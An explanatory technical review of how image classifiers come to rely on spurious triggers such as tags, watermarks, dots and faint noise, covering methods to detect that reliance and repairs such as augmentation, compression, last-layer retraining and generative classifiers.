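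### A test with triggers that users did not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made that comparison systematically. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone maturity, knee X-rays labelled by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, one class carried a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the trigger.

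The researchers confirmed each network's dependence on the trigger with a version of the swap test. They added the trigger to images that the network did not assign to the marked class and counted how many changed to that class. They counted a network as dependent if more than 85% changed, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every trigger and class.

They then measured how alike the two maps in each pair looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

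| Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on marked images, and an ideal map showing only the trigger | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Normal and dependent networks, both on marked images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal and dependent networks, both on unmarked images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The maps of dependent networks highlighted the tag but not the blur. Normal networks often seemed to use the tag too. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of dependent networks (0.71), so a user could easily have mistaken a normal network for a dependent one.

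The last row represents a user who doesn't know the trigger and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this user would not discover the tag from the maps. Their figures only partly support this, since three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' maps looked quite different. However, a user with one network has nothing to compare it with, and two normal networks trained from different starting points may also produce different maps. The row also describes an unfavourable case. When a trigger has full coverage, every image of the class in an ordinary test set carries it, so the user would see marked images without looking for them.

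Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation:

- Concept activation measures whether a label's score rises when the network's internal state moves towards a concept that the user has illustrated with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Tests of other concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, gave no sign that anything was wrong.
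- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the answer to a test image. It could reveal a trigger only if the user chose a test image that contained it and noticed the same mark on the training images in the list.

In a study, 200 participants saw a dog breed classifier's answers, in most cases with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants were told about possible triggers.

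| Explanation shown | Not told: normal / dependent network | Told: normal / dependent network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Among people who had no warning, maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the dependent network by a point, to the middle of the scale. The median rating was a clear rejection only among people who had a warning and saw concept scores. The warning made no difference to the median rating among people who saw maps.

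Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the way Adebayo and colleagues scored similarity. Maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any network, scored 0.996 on both comparisons between normal and dependent networks, while ideal maps scored 0.991 and 0.990. The scores therefore did not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

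Instead, they trained a second classifier to tell from a single map whether the network depended on a trigger. For each trigger, they trained 100 dependent and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. With a small square in the corner as the trigger, the second classifier was right 80% of the time on one collection and 100% on another, where guessing would give 50%. On the second collection, it was right every time even for unmarked images of classes that had never carried the square, although people could see nothing unusual in those maps.

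The maps evidently contain more information than people can see in them. But the second classifier was trained on 70 networks known to depend on the same trigger and 70 known not to, so this result does not show how to find a trigger nobody suspects.

### Averaging maps over parts of the object

A single saliency map can be unrepresentative, and thousands are too many for a person to study. Hinns and Martens (2025) combine many maps by object part in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. A segmentation program outlines named parts in each image, such as eyes, mane and hooves. The method averages the attribution over the pixels of each part, ranks the parts, and averages the results over all the images. A watermark counts as one part even if it is in a different corner each time.

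Researchers trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, using training data in which some zebra images had a watermark in a random corner. The watermark's text varied, but its colour and size did not. They trained separate networks with different proportions of the zebra images watermarked, then analysed each network on the same watermarked test images.

From about 15% coverage, the watermark was among the most influential parts. Test accuracy changed little until coverage passed 25%, when removing the watermark from the test images lowered it by 3.6 percentage points. The eyes continued to rank high, so the networks were still using the animals as well. This fits the training data, since 75% of all images have no watermark even when half of the zebras do. At the other extreme, a network learned only the watermark. It classified every unmarked image as a horse, and its accuracy fell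 by 50 percentage points.

A network can depend partly on a trigger, so that it does well in the removal test but might still misclassify a horse with a watermark. A swap test might have revealed this partial dependence at low coverage too, as it did in the experiments with textures on CIFAR-10.

Part of the objection by Clark and colleagues does not apply to these results, because the test images stayed the same and only the training changed. The way the contributions were calculated may also explain why coverage made such a difference here. Hinns and Martens averaged positive and negative contributions before discarding the sign, so opposite contributions cancelled out. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign at every pixel first, which lets contributions along the edges of an unused mark add up.

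The researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts to outline, so the experiment does not show that the method finds unsuspected triggers. The program can also choose the parts itself, but it may miss a small mark. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation for a similar purpose, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

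### Replacing a cue's traces layer by layer

Sensitivity maps show how strongly a network responds to each pixel, but researchers can also change the network's intermediate computations. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that responded to a sticker. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, change the computation one layer at a time to find where a cue's influence can still be undone.

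Researchers run the trained network on two versions of an image, one with the trigger and one without it, and store the internal states at every layer. They then rerun the version with the trigger, but at one chosen layer they replace the states at the trigger's location with those from the version without it. The remaining layers continue from this mixture. The researchers do this separately for each layer.

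Let z be the score of the originally predicted label with the cue, z₀ the score without it, and z_l the score after a replacement at layer l. The withdrawability of the cue at that layer is

W_l = (z − z_l) / (z − z₀)

Suppose the score for "stop" is 8 with the yellow square and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.6, withdrawability is (8 − 2.6)/(8 − 2), or 0.9, so the replacement undoes nearly all of the square's effect. If replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.4, withdrawability is 0.1.

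Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two sets of composite pictures, one of birds and one of cars. In 86% to 93% of cases, withdrawability fell to a low level and stayed there. The median point for this was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the difference between the two runs had usually begun to spread beyond the cue's location. Replacing the states at that location no longer reversed the decision, because other parts of the network already carried the cue's influence.

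Part of this result follows from how the networks are built. A standard vision transformer collects information from all parts of the image in a separate token and bases its answer on that token alone. The replacements left this token unchanged, so a replacement after the last layer could not have affected the answer. The depth at which the replacements stop controlling the answer is therefore more informative than the fact that they stop. The cues were backgrounds and accompanying objects, not small marks. Wang and Lu kept only cases in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score, so the percentages do not show how often networks depend on such cues.

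The paper's subtitle refers to classifiers that "keep using visual cues after they are removed", meaning removed partway through one pass. If a photograph never had a yellow square, no trace of one enters the network at any layer. The classifier may still fail to recognise the stop sign, because training never gave it another way to do so. That failure depends on what the classifier learned, which the removal test addresses and withdrawability does not.

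### Finding a suspect and testing it

The removal and swap tests establish that the classifier depends on the trigger, because they change the trigger and measure what happens to the answer. Inspection is more useful for suggesting what to change. A developer could examine maps of ordinary test images, note any mark that recurs, and add or remove it.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applies a test of this kind to attribution maps. It treats a map as a claim about what causes the network's answer, and accepts it only if altering the highlighted regions affects that answer more than altering regions chosen by a trivial rule. No attribution method passed on one detector of AI-generated images, but most of the same methods passed on another, so a method that works on one network may not work on the next.

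The same study describes a shortcut that would be hard to see on any map. The study's real photographs had all passed through one online service and its synthetic images through one generator's software, so the detector could tell them apart by traces of this processing. Such traces have no specific location to highlight, and neither does a blurred background or a faint pattern over the whole image. A visible trigger can also be hard to spot on a map if it lies on top of the object, like the watermark across ImageNet's carton images.

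Developers can search the images, rather than the network, for features that a classifier might rely on. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, train a program to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They then vary the numbers most closely related to the label, one at a time, to show a person what each one changes in the picture. In a collection of lemon photographs, this revealed that the bad lemons tended to be photographed from closer up, a link they believe nobody had reported before. In photographs of faces, it revealed a link with gender that attribution maps had not made obvious.

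This method finds correlations in the data, which a classifier may not have learned. The method may also miss a small trigger, because a few pixels contribute little to the reconstruction error. The shortcuts it found in images were all large or widespread features, such as colour, background and patient position.

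## Attempts to restore recognition without the trigger

Repairing a classifier can also test why it fails. If it fails on unmarked images because the trigger accompanied the label in training, breaking that link should restore its accuracy on them. If accuracy stays low, either the link was not the cause or the repair did not break it. Any gain in accuracy should be compared with a control, because many repairs also improve ordinary training. The simplest control is to apply the same repair to a classifier trained on images that never had a trigger.

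### Changing the training images

The team with the stamped stop signs could erase the yellow squares, put squares on signs of all types at random, or add unstamped stop signs. All three break the link between the square and the stop-sign label, but the resulting classifiers may respond differently to a square in a later image.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made a similar comparison with backgrounds. They used Waterbirds, a collection of composite pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. The researchers could control how often the background matched the bird, although a whole background is not a small trigger. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. A low figure usually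 comes from birds on the wrong background, so the measure resembles a swap test. The networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on land or water | Worst-group accuracy, birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Background matches in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
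| Plain grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Using random backgrounds to break the link raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 91.9%, which is good evidence that the link caused the errors. Deleting the backgrounds gave the best result on grey test images but only 75.2% on images with landscapes, which that network had not been trained to ignore. Erasing a trigger is therefore reasonable if the trigger will not appear in use, but random placement is safer if it might.

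The 5% of exceptions in the second row nearly doubled worst-group accuracy. In theory a single exception can be enough, but the experiments with faint patterns needed far more.

Developers can also balance a training set by discarding images. The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, but its smallest group has 56, so cutting all four groups to that size would leave 224. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for training on a balanced subset, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on the whole set. Accuracy improved because the discarded images were the ones that made the background useful for predicting the label.

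Li and colleagues tested random placement by overlaying ImageNet's carton watermark on training images at random and retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50. Adding the watermark to test images then lowered overall accuracy by 5.78 percentage points, compared with 25.40 for a last layer retrained without the overlays. Some of this improvement may come from practice at recognising objects behind text. The increase in carton accuracy when the watermark is added is a more specific measure of the shortcut. It fell from 30 points to 14, or from 15 of the 50 carton photographs in the test to 7, so the retraining reduced the dependence on the watermark but did not remove it.

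### Random changes during training

Developers who don't know the trigger cannot erase it, but they can change the training images at random in the hope of disturbing it. Wu and colleagues tried several techniques on CIFAR-10 images with one altered pixel per class and on images with error-minimising noise:

- Cutout masks a random patch of each image.
- RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations, such as rotations and colour changes.
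- Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.
- Adversarial training searches for a small change to each image that increases the loss, then trains on the changed image with its correct label. In the main experiment, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training method | Unaltered training images | One altered pixel per class | Error-minimising noise | Pixel and noise together |
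|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.01% | 15.56% | 19.58% | 16.67% |
| Mixup | 94.75% | 33.13% | 38.18% | 23.23% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 61.68% | 25.83% | 24.38% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 71.18% | 51.66% | 39.62% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 79.70% | 36.26% | 33.85% |
| Adversarial | 82.72% | 11.08% | 83.02% | 10.61% |
| Adversarial and Cutout | 84.58% | 24.60% | 84.24% | 23.78% |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.50% | 44.86% | 85.06% | 46.23% |

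Masking raised accuracy by 46 points for the altered pixel but by less than one point for unaltered images, so a general improvement in training cannot explain the gain. A mask that covers a quarter of the image hides any given pixel in roughly a quarter of the passes through the training set. Over 200 passes, the network processes each photograph about 50 times without its trigger, and only the object then predicts the label.

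RandAugment can move the pixel and change its colour. This fits the earlier finding that a pixel does much less damage when only its position or only its colour is consistent.

For the faint noise, the order reverses and adversarial training works better than masking, because the part of the pattern left outside the mask still identifies the class. Adversarial training gave 83.02%, about the same as it gave on unaltered images, so it removed nearly all the harm. With the altered pixel, it gave 11.08%, lower than ordinary training. A change of 8 can cancel a pattern no stronger than 8, but it barely affects a pixel with an extreme colour. The same changes also disturb the object, which may have made the pixel relatively more useful to the classifier.

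Each repair worked best on the trigger it could disrupt. This reversal is stronger evidence than any single gain, because a repair that simply made networks better would have helped with both triggers.

### Matching the repair to the trigger

Wu and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing local changes, such as masks, from changes to the whole image. Another of their experiments suggests that how much a single point in the image can change also matters. They repeated adversarial training but limited the total straight-line distance between the original and changed images instead of the change to each colour value.

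| Limit on distance | Unaltered training images | One altered pixel per class | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.68% | 43.26% | 71.00% |
| 1 | 82.58% | 50.29% | 81.75% |
| 2 | 73.45% | 73.70% | 74.51% |

Changing a pixel from black to white covers a distance of about 1.73, so a limit of 2 lets the search overwrite the pixel completely. The network then does as well as one trained on unaltered images. An adversarial method can evidently remove a local trigger, but the larger limit also allows more damage to the object, which considerably lowers accuracy on unaltered training images, to 73.45%.

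Random augmentations restore less accuracy when each class has more altered pixels. Accuracy under Cutout fell from 61.68% to 39.99% with two altered pixels per class and to 20.15% with four. Under RandAugment, it fell from 71.18% to 46.45% and 33.51%, respectively. One likely reason is that a single mask seldom hides all the altered pixels, and any left visible still indicate the class. When both the pixel and the noise were present, no method exceeded 46.23% accuracy.

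The carton watermark shows the same limitation in a real collection. Li and colleagues reported that adding it to test images raised carton accuracy by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 32 points for one trained with Cutout, whose single mask rarely hides all of the text. The gain was 22 points with CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another and mixes their labels.

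### Compression and learned augmentation

Compression is another way to counter a faint pattern, because the pattern has to survive in the stored image. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tested simple compression on 12 kinds of faint pattern. On CIFAR-10 it restored accuracy to 81.73% on average, 37.97 percentage points higher than the best earlier methods that process images before training.

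The three forms of compression were conversion to greyscale, JPEG, and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. Greyscale removes differences in colour, while JPEG discards much of the fine detail that people hardly notice. Both also discard some information about the object, which may explain part of the gap between 81.73% accuracy and the roughly 94% that a ResNet-18 reaches on unaltered images. Accuracy recovered without any new photographs or labels, as it did when Cai and colleagues removed fine detail.

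Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to find suitable transformations automatically:

1. They trained a network on the altered images until it relied on the pattern.
2. With that network fixed, a program learned combinations of up to 18 transformations that increased its loss. A penalty discouraged changes that made the image look very different.
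3. They trained a new network on images transformed in these ways. For the first 50 of 200 passes, they made several versions of each image and used the one with the highest loss.

The last step was essential. When ordinary training with the learned transformations replaced it, accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 25%, because many of the combinations left too much of the pattern in place.

The table compares the learned combinations with random combinations of the same transformations and with UEraser, an older method that uses three fixed types of transformation. The program learned its combinations only on error-minimising noise.

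| Pattern in the training images | Learned combinations | Random combinations | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Neural tangent patterns | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |

On error-minimising noise, learning gave an accuracy less than three points higher than random choice did, and the older method did better than both. Dang and colleagues don't give the accuracy without a repair, but in the one-pixel study, a ResNet-18 trained on images with the same kind of noise reached 19.58%.

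The learned combinations transferred badly to other patterns. When the program learned a new set on the neural tangent patterns, accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, so most of the earlier failure probably came from using combinations learned on a different pattern. The new search also included greyscale conversion, unlike the first, which may have contributed. Dang and colleagues suggest that the method transfers best between patterns that are similarly easy for a linear classifier to separate. Three patterns are too few to establish this, and UEraser did well on all three without being fitted to any.

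### A lens that erases small triggers

Müller and colleagues put a second system, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier to find and erase triggers during training. One part of the lens produces a map A that marks where to change the image, and another produces replacement content R. For an original image I, the classifier receives

I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I

The replacement covers the original where A is 1 and leaves it unchanged where A is 0. On a stop sign stamped with a yellow square, A would ideally be 1 on the square and 0 elsewhere.

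The classifier learns to reduce its loss while the lens learns to increase it, so the lens learns to erase the features that most help the classifier. Without limits, it would erase the sign itself. To prevent this, the researchers limited the complexity of the part that makes the map and penalised changes beyond a set share of the image. They also gave the classifier an unchanged copy of each image, because without one the classifier stopped using the trigger once the lens had erased it, and the lens then stopped erasing the trigger.

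| Trigger in the training images | Trigger-free accuracy without the lens | Trigger-free accuracy with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten CIFAR-10 classes | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Dot whose colour indicates the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Dot whose position indicates the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| None, geese and pelicans | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Logo on one class | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Watermark across one class | 52.4% | 61.0% |

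The lens restored most of the accuracy lost to the dots and the logo, although the logo figure is uncertain by about nine points either way. The images it produced also support the explanation. The lens recoloured the dot when its colour indicated the class, and filled it with background when its position did. It helped much less with the watermark, which was harder to erase without changing the bird because it spread over the whole image.

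Müller and colleagues measured accuracy on images without dots and found that the best limit for the position dots was about 2.5% of the image, close to the area of the dot, and that a much higher limit damaged the images. A developer whose whole collection carries the trigger could not tune the lens this way. Müller and colleagues' chest X-ray collection had no images without the trigger either, so they could only report that attribution maps shifted from text in the corners towards the lungs.

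### Retraining only the last layer

The repairs described so far change what the whole network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues instead kept a trained network's features and replaced only its last layer. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each combination of bird type and background.

Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network calls it a landbird. If the weights are changed to 3 and 0.2, the same two features give a score of 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the network labels the image correctly.

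On Waterbirds, the new layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy on the original mix of groups fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when the background usually indicates the right answer. On photographs of faces, only 1% of which showed blond men, worst-group accuracy for recognising blond hair rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

These gains show that a network can have good features and still answer poorly. But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which could have supplied the features of birds and faces. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a second picture. When the upper digit always matched the label, the networks got 0% of the worst group right. A new last layer still restored high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing.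 If it was a photograph of a car or truck, the new layer did so only when the networks' original training had included some images whose upper digit did not match the label.

Training in which every photograph carries a small trigger resembles the hardest of these cases. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a network with one altered pixel per class and found that a new last layer raised accuracy to only 47.70%. Last-layer retraining therefore works best when earlier training, or exceptions in the training data, led the network to learn the object.

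The last layer is only part of the problem. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed shape rather than texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to accidental cues.

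### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns which label goes with an image. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, then chooses the class under which a new image would be most probable. For an image x and a label y, it chooses the label with the largest value of

p(x | y) · p(y)

where p(x | y) is the probability of the image given the class and p(y) is how common the class is. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a photograph, they added noise to it, had the model estimate the noise once for each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest error.

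Generative training should weaken the effect of the shared error. The yellow square takes up only a few pixels of a stop sign photograph, and a generative model has to predict the other pixels too, so it continues to learn about the sign. In a text task, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that updates from examples that fitted the accidental cue soon became very small in the ordinary classifier but did not shrink in the generative one.

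When every network was trained from scratch, the generative classifier reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary classifiers. On tissue images from a hospital not used in training, the generative classifier's accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary classifiers. The generative classifier had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

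None of these benchmarks has an added trigger, and there is reason to doubt that the method would work if every training image of a class had one. If every stop sign in training has a yellow square in one corner, a model of stop signs assigns an extremely low probability to a corner without the square. The classifier could then reject an unmarked stop sign even though it has learned the octagon well.

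A linear model that Li, Kumar and Pathak study makes this precise. One feature represents the object, with an average of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation σ within each class. The other represents the cue, and its sign matches the label in a share ρ of the images. A linear generative classifier weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within the classes. With unlimited data, the cue's contribution to the score of a typical image, relative to the object's, is

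(2ρ − 1)σ² / (4ρ(1 − ρ))

| Share of images in which the cue matches the label | Relative contribution of the cue, σ = 0.15 | Relative contribution of the cue, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.56 | 8.9 |
| 99.9% | 5.6 | 90 |

When this value is above 1, a misleading cue overrides the object. In their simulations, Li, Kumar and Pathak used a cue that matched the label 90% of the time. The generative classifier was almost unaffected by it when σ was 0.15, but did worse than an ordinary classifier when σ was 0.6. According to the formula, the cue's contribution grows without limit as its match with the label approaches 100%. The cue's strength has no effect, unlike in the widest-margin example. Real diffusion models are not linear, so testing whether they fail in the same way would require training one on stamped images.

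### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining a network on one collection of images before training it further on another (fine-tuning) could prevent the failure if the network already recognised the objects before it was trained on images with the trigger. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on images with one altered pixel per class, and it still failed to recognise images without the trigger, although they don't report its accuracy.

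On Waterbirds, pretraining appears to have helped a lot. With ordinary training, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while Li, Kumar and Pathak got 32.2% from one trained from scratch. Other training settings may explain part of the difference. The pretrained network scored 94.0% on birds without a background even when the backgrounds in its training images had always matched the bird.

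Both that network and the one-pixel network had full coverage during fine-tuning, so coverage cannot explain why one kept its ability to recognise objects and the other lost it. Two differences in design might:

- A landscape varies from photograph to photograph, while the altered pixel is nearly constant. The network can learn the pixel faster, which leaves less error to maintain the features of the object.
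- ImageNet is much larger and more varied than CIFAR-10, so training on it may produce features that survive fine-tuning better.

The size of the updates could also matter. If Wu and colleagues fine-tuned with updates as large as those they used for training from scratch, the network may have lost much of what it had learned in pretraining before it began to rely on the pixel. Freezing the pretrained layers removes that risk. The texture experiments fit this idea, since linear classifiers on fixed features labelled images by the object far more often than networks trained from scratch did.

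The one-pixel result is also little evidence about faint patterns, since a pretrained network may respond to them quite differently. To separate the effects of pretraining from those of the trigger, one could fine-tune the same ImageNet network on both kinds of trigger, freezing the early layers in some runs and training them in others.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

These repairs can all look successful if the test covers only one cue. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars image collection to test what happens with two. Each image shows a car in front of a city or country scene, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell typical city cars, such as saloons, from typical country ones, such as trucks. In training, the scene and the object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so neither matched in only 0.25%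 of images.

The table shows how accuracy changed when one or both cues contradicted the car. "Balanced" training used a subset in which the named cue no longer predicted the label.

| Training method | Accuracy on the training mix | Change, scene wrong | Change, object wrong | Change, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 points | −11.2 points | −69.2 points |
| Balanced for scene | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
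| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| New last layer, balanced for both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Balancing for the scene removed the network's dependence on it but more than tripled the drop in accuracy when the object was wrong. Balancing for the object had the opposite effect. The shared error may explain this. Once the scene no longer reduces the training loss, more error remains for the object to reduce, and the object is still easier to learn than the shape of the car.

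Balancing also discards about 90% of the images, including most of those in which the other cue is wrong. Removing these exceptions could have caused some of the increase, but not all of it, because a method that kept all the images and gave more weight to the worst group had a similar effect. When that method used only the scene labels, the loss from a wrong object rose from about 11 points to 26.9.

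Methods that try to find the exceptions without labels have the same difficulty. They train a first network briefly and assume that its mistakes are the images on which the cue is wrong. After one pass through the training set, the network's answers matched the scene 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, they matched the scene 71.2% of the time and the object more than 70%. With EIIL, one of these methods, using the network from the first pass reduced the loss from a wrong scene to 4.2 points but raised the loss from a wrong object to 24.7. With the network from the second pass, the loss was 21.5 points from a wrong scene and 6.8 from a wrong object, so one extra pass reversed which cue the repair strengthened.

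The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. For example, training the last layer on images with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, but that is a difference of three photographs. Many of the other increases that Li and colleagues report on ImageNet are less than 10% of the original effect.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes a repair that trains a separate last layer for each cue, using images in which that cue has been changed. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the other layers' answers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 96.7% on images with the same mix of cues as the training set. It was 2.1 points lower when the scene was unusual for the type of car, 2.7 lower when the accompanying object was, and 5.9 lower when both were. The method needs no labels for the cues in each image, but developers must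 know which cues to change, so it does not protect against a trigger they have not noticed.
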